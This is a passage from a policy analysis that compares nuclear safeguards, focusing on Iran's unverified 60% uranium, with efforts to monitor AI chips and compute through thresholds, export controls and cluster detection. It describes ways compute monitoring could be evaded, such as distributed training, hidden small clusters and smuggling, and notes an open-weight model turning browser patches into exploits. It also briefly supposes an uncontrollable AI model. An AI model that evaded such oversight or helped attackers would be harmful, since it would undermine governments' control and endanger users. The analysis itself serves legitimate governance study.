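More of the plutonium comes from civilian power programmes, and about 430 tonnes is not available for weapons. But civilian status does not guarantee inspection. The IPFM does not include Britain's 116.8 tonnes, the largest civilian stock, in its safeguarded total.

Outsiders must rely on estimates for unmonitored stocks, without the accounts that inspectors would have. A 1% error in the plutonium total would be 5.7 tonnes, or more than 700 significant quantities. China last reported its civilian plutonium for 2016, when it declared 40.9 kilograms. India and Pakistan are still producing material for weapons, Israel probably is, and North Korea is able to.

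Efforts to reduce the stocks have also stalled. In May 2025, the United States ended a programme to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium, and offered the material to industry. In October 2025, Russia formally left an agreement that required both countries to dispose of plutonium from their weapons programmes. France has said it will make new warheads, as necessary, from material it recovered when it cut its arsenal in the 1990s.

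Safeguards can help detect a new country's attempt to build a bomb, but not a theft from a Russian or American weapons store. Detecting such a theft depends on each government's own guards and inventory records.

### Iran's unverified uranium

Iran has no nuclear weapons and is a party to the NPT, so its uranium is among the small share of the world's stock that inspectors are supposed to track. Before June 2025, inspectors were at Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

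The best account of what inspectors knew is the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026), which estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025. Most of it was enriched to 5% or less, but 440.9 kilograms was enriched to up to 60%. No other country without nuclear weapons has produced and accumulated uranium at that level under the NPT. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this more enriched uranium and estimated the other 8 kilograms from declarations and operating records. Those 8 kilograms contained at most 4.8 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a fifth of a significant quantity.

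At 60% enrichment, the IAEA's yardstick of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per device corresponds to

25 kg ÷ 0.60 ≈ 42 kg

of uranium, and 440.9 ÷ 42 is a little over ten. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, accordingly told the Associated Press in 2025 that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to make them. He added that this did not mean Iran had one.

Monitoring of Iran's nuclear program already had gaps. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to information and sites, including undeclared ones. The IAEA also lost access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, so it knew much more about Iran's uranium than about the country's capacity to enrich more.

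On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day and the visit never took place. Seventeen months later, the agency said it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

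The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. In September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran cancelled it on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution. The IAEA (2026) told the Board in March that inspectors had returned to sites the June attacks had not damaged, but that Iran had given them neither access to the bombed sites nor reports on the material there. Money was a minor obstacle by comparison. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of the additional monitoring planned under Iran's protocol and the 2015 nuclear deal at €10.4 million a year.

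In early February 2026, the IAEA saw satellite images of regular vehicle traffic at a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. It asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped all verification there. Inspectors returned in June but visited only the Bushehr power station, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel.

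Donald Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum on 17 June, according to the condensed text of the IAEA's November report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). It envisaged a final agreement on Iran's enriched uranium, including dilution inside the country under IAEA supervision. On 8 July, Trump declared the memorandum over. The Times of Israel reports in *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* that the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, for the first time in twenty years.

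On 13 November 2026, Grossi reported that the IAEA still could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms, or of another 8,599.6 kilograms of uranium at lower enrichment. He wrote that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. Iran had told the IAEA that normal inspections were impossible while the American president was publicly threatening its nuclear sites. It also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its programme.

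The Board met the following week. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), a Reuters report, says that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November. They said the IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge for a year and a half, and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. Grossi proposed a gradual return. Iran has not softened its position since. On 29 November, its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

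### Unverified does not mean diverted

The IAEA's inability to rule out diversion does not mean that it has found that Iran diverted anything. Tabnak, an Iranian news site, makes this point in introducing the November report, and although it has reasons to do so, the point is correct. Inspectors would be equally unable to verify the uranium whether Iran had moved it to a secret workshop or it was still under rubble at Isfahan.

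Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is some evidence of concealment, since a government with nothing to hide would usually gain by letting inspectors confirm it. The evidence is weaker than it would be in peacetime, because an accurate inspection report would also tell the United States and Israel where the uranium is, and they have twice attacked shortly after the IAEA published findings on Iran. Even a government that had diverted nothing might prefer to keep the location secret. The IAEA replies that the safeguards agreement remains binding under any circumstances, but Iran's legal obligations have little bearing on where the uranium is.

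The evidence available to outsiders suggests, if anything, that the uranium has not been moved. Grossi said in March that a significant amount of the 60% material was in the Isfahan tunnels, and in June that the "widespread impression" was that the stock had not moved. In October, he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). But satellite images show only the tunnel entrances, and the vehicles seen in February could have been there for many reasons. Iran held the 60% uranium as hexafluoride, and all of it would fill only about 130 litres, not counting the containers, so a few vehicles could have moved it.

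The inspection system has failed to keep track of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%. In early June 2025, inspectors could probably have noticed within weeks if enough for a single device had gone missing. Since then, Iran could have removed the whole stock of 440.9 kilograms without their knowing.

Even after the bombing and the loss of inspections, Iran would still need fissile material to make a nuclear weapon. It would have to recover this uranium, enrich more, or get fissile material from somewhere else. The old accounts remain a useful starting point for any future search because they record how much uranium inspectors need to find, its enrichment and its chemical form. They can't set an upper limit on what Iran has now, since it may have enriched more at a site that nobody has inspected.

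Even with full access, inspectors might not be able to account for all the uranium. They would have to measure what they found and compare it with the figures from June 2025, and some of the uranium may have leaked from damaged containers or be impossible to recover. If a tenth of the uranium enriched to 60% had been lost this way, the shortfall would be 44 kilograms, slightly more than the IAEA's benchmark for one device. Inspectors could not tell from accounting alone whether that material had been lost or diverted.

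## Does a dangerous AI project always need advanced chips?

Inspectors have lost track of Iran's uranium, but they still know roughly how much a bomb would take. The number of AI chips needed for a given result, by contrast, keeps falling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that takes 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 but only about 1,000 in 2024. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that researchers often use as a unit for comparing others.) The number also depends on the project's aim, which might be to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), to reproduce an ability that someone else's model already has, or only to run an existing model.

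### Training, reproducing and running

A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development.

Estimates for individual models fit this range. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though it labels the figure speculative. The example chip from the first section, running at 40% of its peak of 10^15 operations a second, performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. Training Grok 4 on such chips would have taken about 40,000 chip-years, or just under five months on 100,000 chips.

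Reproducing Grok 4's abilities took much less compute. In January 2026, six months after Grok 4's release, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scores slightly higher on Epoch's index of overall ability. Its training took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than an eightieth of Grok 4's compute. That is about 460 chip-years, or roughly 1,800 chips for three months. The comparison exaggerates how fast the required compute usually falls, because Grok 4 probably used much more than its abilities required, even at the time. OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, scored higher with perhaps an eighth of the compute.

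Running a finished model requires enough memory to hold its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. According to Barnett, the top models that anyone can download need about 1 terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen of them could hold such a model, and a few more would provide working space.

### How fast does the minimum fall?

Take a model that needs 10^26 FLOP to train. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP per chip per year, that is about 8,000 chip-years. Suppose that better methods divide the compute needed for the same result by a constant factor g every year. After y years, the project needs

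8,000 ÷ g^y chip-years

Over five years, the requirement falls by a factor of 243 to about 33 chip-years if g is 3, and by a factor of 7,776 to about one chip-year if g is 6. Doubling g makes the remaining requirement 32 times smaller, so the result depends heavily on the estimate of g.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, and many policy proposals rely on it. Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models tested on different benchmarks onto one scale, gets about 6 with its main method, and 10 and 20 with two others. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli finds that most methods give 2.5 to 3.5 but settles on a best guess of about 6.3. The headline figure in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is a weighted average, and it implies that the compute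 needed for a given ability halves every two months. Ho reviews these estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and raises his own best guess to 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

Starting from 8,000 chip-years, these rates give very different results:

| Yearly reduction in compute | Requirement after five years | Origin of the rate |
|---|---|---|
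| 2× | 250 chip-years | low end of Ho's range |
| 3× | 33 chip-years | Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate |
| 6× | 1 chip-year | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method |
| 10× | one chip for a month | Ho's best guess |
| 60× | one chip for five minutes | MIRI |

The last row is a good reason not to treat the formula as a forecast. The formula uses a constant rate, but a rate that describes a year or two of catching up can't continue until a frontier model takes five minutes to train.

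Even the rates for past years are uncertain, because developers rarely publish their training compute and the estimates often depend on a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, and Ho estimates that it used about a fifth of the compute for similar performance. Extrapolating from this pair alone would give a reduction of 5^12, or about 240 million times, in a year. Ho also reports a criticism that his 2024 method treats all developers as equally good at any given date. Correcting that assumption might make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower. Developers can also tune models to do well on the benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. Ho still thinks a reduction of several times a year is likely, because quite different methods support it.

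The size of the training run may matter too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. At about 10^15 FLOP, a tiny run by current standards, the improvements it tested cut the compute needed by a combined factor of about 8. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the factor is more than 20,000. For large runs, this means the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.2 a year, which would leave roughly 145 chip-years after five years in the example. It also suggests that the minimum may fall more slowly as it gets smaller, since the improvements that help most with very large runs do less for small ones. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the result for large runs depends on extrapolating the trend across five orders of magnitude.

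Some of the savings are available only to developers who build on an existing model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute. That 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model, so a project that reproduces an ability this way needs few chips only because someone else has already used many. Distillation also doesn't produce a model better than the best existing one.

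### Weights that already exist

A project doesn't need to train a model if it can get a finished one, most easily by downloading an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score raises the average lag to six months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found in June that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier.

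The real lag is probably longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and companies sometimes don't release their most capable models. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight. For tests of hacking ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026. Even eight months is a short time for a government to prepare for a new ability before anyone can download a model that has it.

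These models can already do some harm. Later that month, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each.

The largest open-weight models need a small cluster, but smaller ones can run on a single chip made for video games. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models running on one such chip, Nvidia's RTX 5090, matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The chip cost less than $2,500 and has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model of about 40 billion parameters if each is stored in roughly half a byte. The lag was about seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and about twelve months when people compared the models' answers. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks,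 so the lag in ordinary use may be longer. This is Epoch's latest estimate for consumer chips, and it was more than a year old by the end of 2026.

Even if a developer keeps the weights private, someone may copy or steal them. Accountancy does little to detect this, because copying a file, unlike taking plutonium, leaves the owner with no less than before. A developer that deletes a dangerous model also can't easily prove it has done so, because training normally puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves more along the way. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He therefore thinks governments should stop the training of such models, since controlling them afterwards would mean monitoring even small clusters of chips.

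### How small is too small to matter?

Any system that monitors chips has to ignore some of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues at MIRI (2025), contains a draft treaty that proposes in detail where to draw the line. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

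The example chip is roughly as fast as an H100, so sixteen of them would deliver

16 × 1.3 × 10^22 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

in a year. An unmonitored cluster of the largest permitted size would take about five years to reach the banned level. It could pass 10^22 FLOP, where a project would need approval, in less than three weeks. The cluster limit therefore gives good protection against a single cluster secretly doing a banned run, but little against smaller runs that someone should have declared.

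That protection would weaken as methods improved. Scher and colleagues point out that if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the size of cluster that inspectors must watch falls threefold too. The limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about 5 after one year and 2 after two years, and after three years even a single H100 would exceed it. Sudden drops in the compute needed are also possible. Ho's 2024 paper estimated that the transformer alone cut it by a factor of about seven, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

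The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into more capable general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues admit that this is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they think compliance could be verified because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work. Their proposal still gives up much of what makes a material chokepoint attractive. Inspectors would have to find out what researchers are working on as well as count objects, whereas nuclear inspectors don't have to stop physicists from reducing the need for plutonium.

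The thresholds are also much less certain than the IAEA's significant quantities. Experts disagree by a factor of eight about the plutonium needed for a bomb, but Scher and colleagues say nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, which is why they chose low limits. Training DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, two models with published weights, took four to five times the compute the treaty would allow. The draft permits the use of existing models, so people could keep running these two, but nobody could train a replacement on the same scale.

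Other proposals set much higher thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 operations a second for a cluster as levels that would trigger closer scrutiny. Such a cluster would have about 100,000 of the example chips, more than 6,000 times the draft treaty's limit. At 40% use, it would complete 10^25 FLOP in three days. A cluster a tenth of the size could do the same run in a month while staying below the speed threshold, so regulators would have to rely mainly on the threshold for total training compute to catch it.

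Al Ramiah and colleagues expect any fixed threshold to go out of date. They suggest that a panel of experts revise it regularly, lowering it when a new model matches an older one's performance with less compute. This would keep the threshold in line with known methods, but the panel would learn of a more efficient method only after someone had used it. A lower threshold also wouldn't stop people from using model weights that are already in circulation.

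### Training over the internet

A project could also spread a large training run over many small clusters. The chips in an ordinary training run exchange results constantly, so developers put them in one building with very fast links. In some newer methods, each site works alone for a while and exchanges only occasional updates, which an ordinary internet connection may carry. Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on this kind of training.

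Distributed training still requires compute, and inefficient coordination may increase the amount. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes at least 8,000 chip-years, or about 500 clusters of 16 chips running for a year. At the draft treaty's prices, those chips would cost $250 million. But the treaty bans training at 10^24 FLOP, which takes only about 80 chip-years. Five permitted clusters could do that in a year if linking them caused no loss of efficiency, and their chips would cost $2.5 million.

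Spreading chips across small clusters therefore makes them harder to track. The minimum quantity, m*, stays about the same, but a monitor who can see only clusters of more than 16 chips would miss all of it. The nuclear equivalent is taking a little plutonium from each of many sites. Nuclear inspectors try to account for the stock at every declared site, whereas the draft treaty excludes small clusters by design.

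Barnett discusses several responses. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would restrict the size of the models they can train, or lower the permitted number of chips. Internet providers could look for the traffic patterns of distributed training, though a competent project might disguise them, and intelligence agencies could search for such projects directly. These measures would bring monitoring closer to ordinary computer users. They might still be practical against a project that needs 500 clusters, because that many purchases, sites and people are hard to hide, but a project that needs only five would be much harder to find.

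### When a project still needs many chips

The falling minimum applies to a fixed ability. Some projects would be dangerous only if their models were as good as anyone else's, and better methods help their rivals too. Researchers describe this with "effective compute", E, where

E = efficiency gain × training compute

More efficient methods help two projects equally if both know them, so the one with a hundred times the compute has a hundred times the effective compute. A government that wants a lasting military or economic lead over another large power therefore still needs a large stock of chips, or access to someone else's. A government with fewer chips might catch up for a while by finding a better method, but it would lose that advantage once the method spread.

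Other projects need many copies of a model. If one copy needs 16 chips, a company with 100,000 chips can run 6,250 copies, while a group with 16 can run one. Each copy can usually handle many tasks at once, but that applies to both the company and the group. Companies evidently still buy many chips even when a model fits on a few. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

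But the number of chips needed to run a given number of copies is also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on several benchmarks has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. An operation that needs a data centre today may need only a room of chips in a few years, unless its victims or rivals have scaled up as well.

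The idea that the minimum hardware needed falls over time applies best to a model helping a single attacker. One person who wants to exploit a known software flaw needs a good enough model, but doesn't need to run thousands of copies of it. Better models may help defenders find and repair flaws first, which would make an older model less useful to attackers. But in the Firefox case the model started from the repairs, so repairing the flaws first did not protect users who were still waiting for the update.

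Mass fraud, surveillance of a whole population and simultaneous attacks on many targets depend more on how many copies of a model can run at once. Chip controls can limit the scale of these projects but can't stop someone from running a small version. Chemical weapons are similar, in that an arsenal takes tonnes of agent but an assassination takes very little.

It is harder to say how much compute a dangerous project would need if AI could do AI research. Barnett fears that a model able to automate the research could drive rapid progress simply by running, which would lower the minimum compute for everyone without another large training run. Epoch AI's Ho thinks a shortage of compute would probably slow this down, because methods that look good in small experiments often fail in large ones. If he is right, a small group with stolen weights would have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test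 them. There is little evidence for either view, and some improvements, such as better training data, may need less large-scale testing.

Building a model that humans could not control might require many advanced chips at first but fewer later. The first such model would probably come from a frontier developer with tens of thousands of chips, so monitoring large clusters could prevent or delay it. If a fixed level of ability is enough to make a model uncontrollable, later projects could reach that level with fewer chips. They could skip training if they obtained the first model's weights.

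## How controllable are advanced chips in practice?

To monitor large clusters of AI chips, governments have to know where the chips are. Chips should be easier to track than plutonium, because each one is a solid object with a serial number and very few companies can make advanced ones. But those companies sell worldwide, and no international inspectorate checks what happens to the chips after they are sold.

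### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips but has no chip factories. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is almost always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC builds the circuits in layers on a silicon disc, using light to print each layer's pattern. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

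A fast processor would spend much of its time waiting for data if it relied on ordinary memory. AI chips therefore have stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor, and only three companies produce it. Packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC dominates this step as well, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) find no alternative at a comparable scale or yield in *How to Catch a GPU*. Server makers then install the chips, often eight to a machine, and data-centre operators link the machines with fast cables.

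| Step | Main companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | over 90% of data-centre GPUs in the early 2020s |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% |
| Fabrication | TSMC | about 90% of contract work on the finest chips in 2020, and almost all advanced processors in 2026 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 100% between them |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | dominant |
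| Data centres | a few large cloud companies and many smaller owners | known companies own about 78% of frontier AI chips |

The older percentages come from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The Nvidia figure covers only GPUs, so it excludes the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

Many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). By this measure, production of advanced chips is at least as concentrated as production of nuclear equipment. But the finished chips are dispersed once they leave the factory, and the difficulty of tracking them mostly starts then.

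How long the concentration lasts depends largely on China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, published in 2025, mentions reported efforts to triple Chinese production of AI chips in 2026, but indirect evidence from that year suggests that demand still exceeds what Chinese factories can supply. GZERO Media reported that Chinese universities and research institutes were buying restricted Nvidia chips as late as November, which they would have less reason to do if they could get enough comparable chips at home. Nvidia disagrees and says, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, that Chinese buyers have no need to smuggle its products because of progress at Huawei, a Chinese rival. Huawei may well have improved, but the claim also suits Nvidia, which officials accuse of doing too little about smuggling.

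China can't buy ASML's EUV machines, but it may still be able to make advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues note that some analysts think other methods could produce high-end chips, though significantly less efficiently. A government that cares enough about AI might accept the inefficiency.

### The argument over compute

Sastry and colleagues give the standard case for governing AI through its hardware. They compare compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, and only compute rates "high" on all four of their properties. Large clusters are detectable because they fill big buildings and use tens of megawatts of power. Access is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Compute is quantifiable because anyone can count chips and look up their speed, and it comes from a concentrated industry. A published algorithm has none of these advantages because it costs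 almost nothing to copy.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no equivalent to fissile material. It describes nuclear non-proliferation as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control an input that nobody else can get without them. Compute is the closest AI has to such an input, but smugglers already move advanced chips to China, Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own, and slightly less advanced expertise is spreading quickly.

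Uranium ore is plentiful. The machinery and know-how needed to turn it into weapon material are scarce, as they are in chipmaking. Several countries outside the original nuclear powers have acquired them, so the nuclear suppliers' lead was temporary too. The article therefore overstates the contrast with chips when it says that nuclear technology depends on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials.

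How long the lead in chips will last matters more than whether it is temporary. A ten-year lead would be quite useful to a government that only wants time to prepare, though useless for a permanent ban on some kind of AI. The sources disagree about how long the lead will last. Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years, and ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks the period in which concentration makes hardware controls practical is already narrowing, but neither source gives a date.

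Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives three reasons for not treating chips as a permanent chokepoint. The first is that smuggling makes controls hard to enforce, which the record below largely supports. The second is that a given ability requires less compute over time. Chatham House cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. But it also accepts that export controls limit the compute available to Chinese companies, and a company that does well with few chips would presumably do better with more.

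Its third reason is that the economic gains from AI go to countries that spread it through society, rather than to whoever builds the best model. That is plausible, but serving millions of users takes a lot of chips. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates that running finished models accounted for 60% of the energy Google used for machine learning between 2019 and 2021, and 90% of Amazon's machine-learning workload. Unless most people use models small enough to run on their own devices, wide use makes chips more important.

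Chatham House proposes combining export controls with compute thresholds, limits on the queries people can run, and checks on who uses frontier models through the cloud. It says any single point of control will be circumvented. That is probably right, but customs officers never stop all smuggling, so it is more useful to ask how many chips get through and what someone could do with them.

### How small a cluster can anyone see?

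How easily a chip cluster can be detected depends heavily on its size. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and would fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with several cooling towers looks unusual from above.

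A cluster of 1,000 chips has cooling equipment that resembles a hospital's or hotel's, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. They caution that their figure of 10,000 chips rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But they also assume that nobody is trying to hide the cluster. If someone is, they think hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out.

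It would be hard to hide the roughly 100,000 chips used to train Grok 4, but a satellite would probably miss the roughly 1,800 chips needed for Kimi K2.5.

Locating a data centre also doesn't show what runs inside it. According to Ansari, software can recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95% accuracy, but only if the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Ansari also notes that the European Union, the United States and Britain have relied on companies to report their own training compute, and none has an independent technical way to check the figures.

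### American controls since 2022

US export controls, which have aimed since 2022 to keep advanced chips out of China, are the best available test of excludability. In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted China's ability to buy or manufacture advanced chips.

BIS has revised the rules repeatedly since then. In October 2023 it replaced its test of how fast chips exchange data with one based on "performance density", a chip's computing speed relative to its size. It also extended licensing to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips through third countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS's *Implementation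 of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) then set out checks for foundries and packaging companies.

Unlike the definition of fissile material, the line between controlled and uncontrolled chips has to move whenever the products change.

US policy on chip exports has also changed direction. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and required licences for chip exports worldwide. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The accompanying guidance warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked violating American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

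The administration later agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip one generation behind its Blackwell line, to China. Donald Trump said 25% would go to the United States, as reported in Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Congressional records cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* show that the Commerce Department approved the sale of about 880,000 H200s and other less advanced chips to Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026. The Pentagon has linked some of the buyers to the Chinese military.

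Approval to export chips does not guarantee their delivery. By early December 2026, Nvidia had told investors that it no longer sold H200s under licence (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Bloomberg). Congress was by then close to passing the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would tighten limits on chipmaking tools.

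The United States could have refused the 880,000 approvals, so they are poor evidence that chips can't be withheld. They do show that a chokepoint held by companies is under constant pressure from people who want to sell through it.

### How many chips get through?

Smuggling is better evidence about excludability, because here the United States said no. The Justice Department has brought roughly six cases, according to GZERO Media. The main American and Taiwanese cases, with their status in press reports up to early December 2026, are:

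| Case | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Texas network, 2025 | $160 million of chips | alleged; federal investigators broke up the network |
| People linked to the server maker Super Micro, 2026 | $510 million to $2.5 billion of servers | charged |
| Taiwan, August 2026 | 74 servers, about $40 million | charged |
| Man arrested in the United States, autumn 2026 | $300 million of chips in servers | charged |
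| Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company | large quantities, no agreed figure | under criminal investigation and on a US trade blacklist |

The two Super Micro figures probably count different things. GZERO Media gives $510 million for servers that the defendants allegedly routed to China, while Engadget gives $2.5 billion for sales to a Bangkok company that allegedly passed the servers on. At least eight smuggling networks have reportedly made deals of over $100 million each, according to a senator's office cited in Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The senator sponsored the bill, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting fines.

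Unnamed American officials believe that smugglers have moved more than 115,000 restricted chips into China. That would be about 0.6% of the world's frontier AI chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten estimate at 20.2 million based on Epoch AI's counts. The United States approved more than seven times as many chips for China as the officials believe were smuggled, though the approved chips were less advanced.

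A leak of 0.6% may be far too much for a monitor of AI projects, though it would be a good result for most export controls. If 115,000 chips like the H100 were gathered in one place, they could repeat Grok 4's training nearly three times a year. The leaked chips are probably scattered among many buyers, which limits what any one buyer can do. But a monitor that tracked 99% of the world's chips could still miss enough to train a frontier model.

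Some of the missing chips should have been noticeable. Officials say that the Bangkok company lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity that its purchases required, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres. A rough calculation gives a similar power requirement. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, $2.5 billion buys some 80,000 chips, which would draw at least 80 megawatts. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is not a "red flag". Companies do buy chips before their buildings are ready, so a mismatch like this can't prove diversion, but it is a good reason to inspect the site.

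### Chips that never cross the border

A company can train a model on rented chips. Before November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips could rent time on them in other countries, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, became a centre for this business. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of its data-centre capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times.

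Unlike fissile material, chips can be used over the internet. An intact seal on a container of plutonium is good evidence that the plutonium is out of use, but an inspector cannot tell from an intact seal on a server who is logged in.

BIS released a rule on rented compute on 16 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that the supplier knows will give a company from China or another restricted country more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. For the example chip from the first section, with a peak of 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, that is

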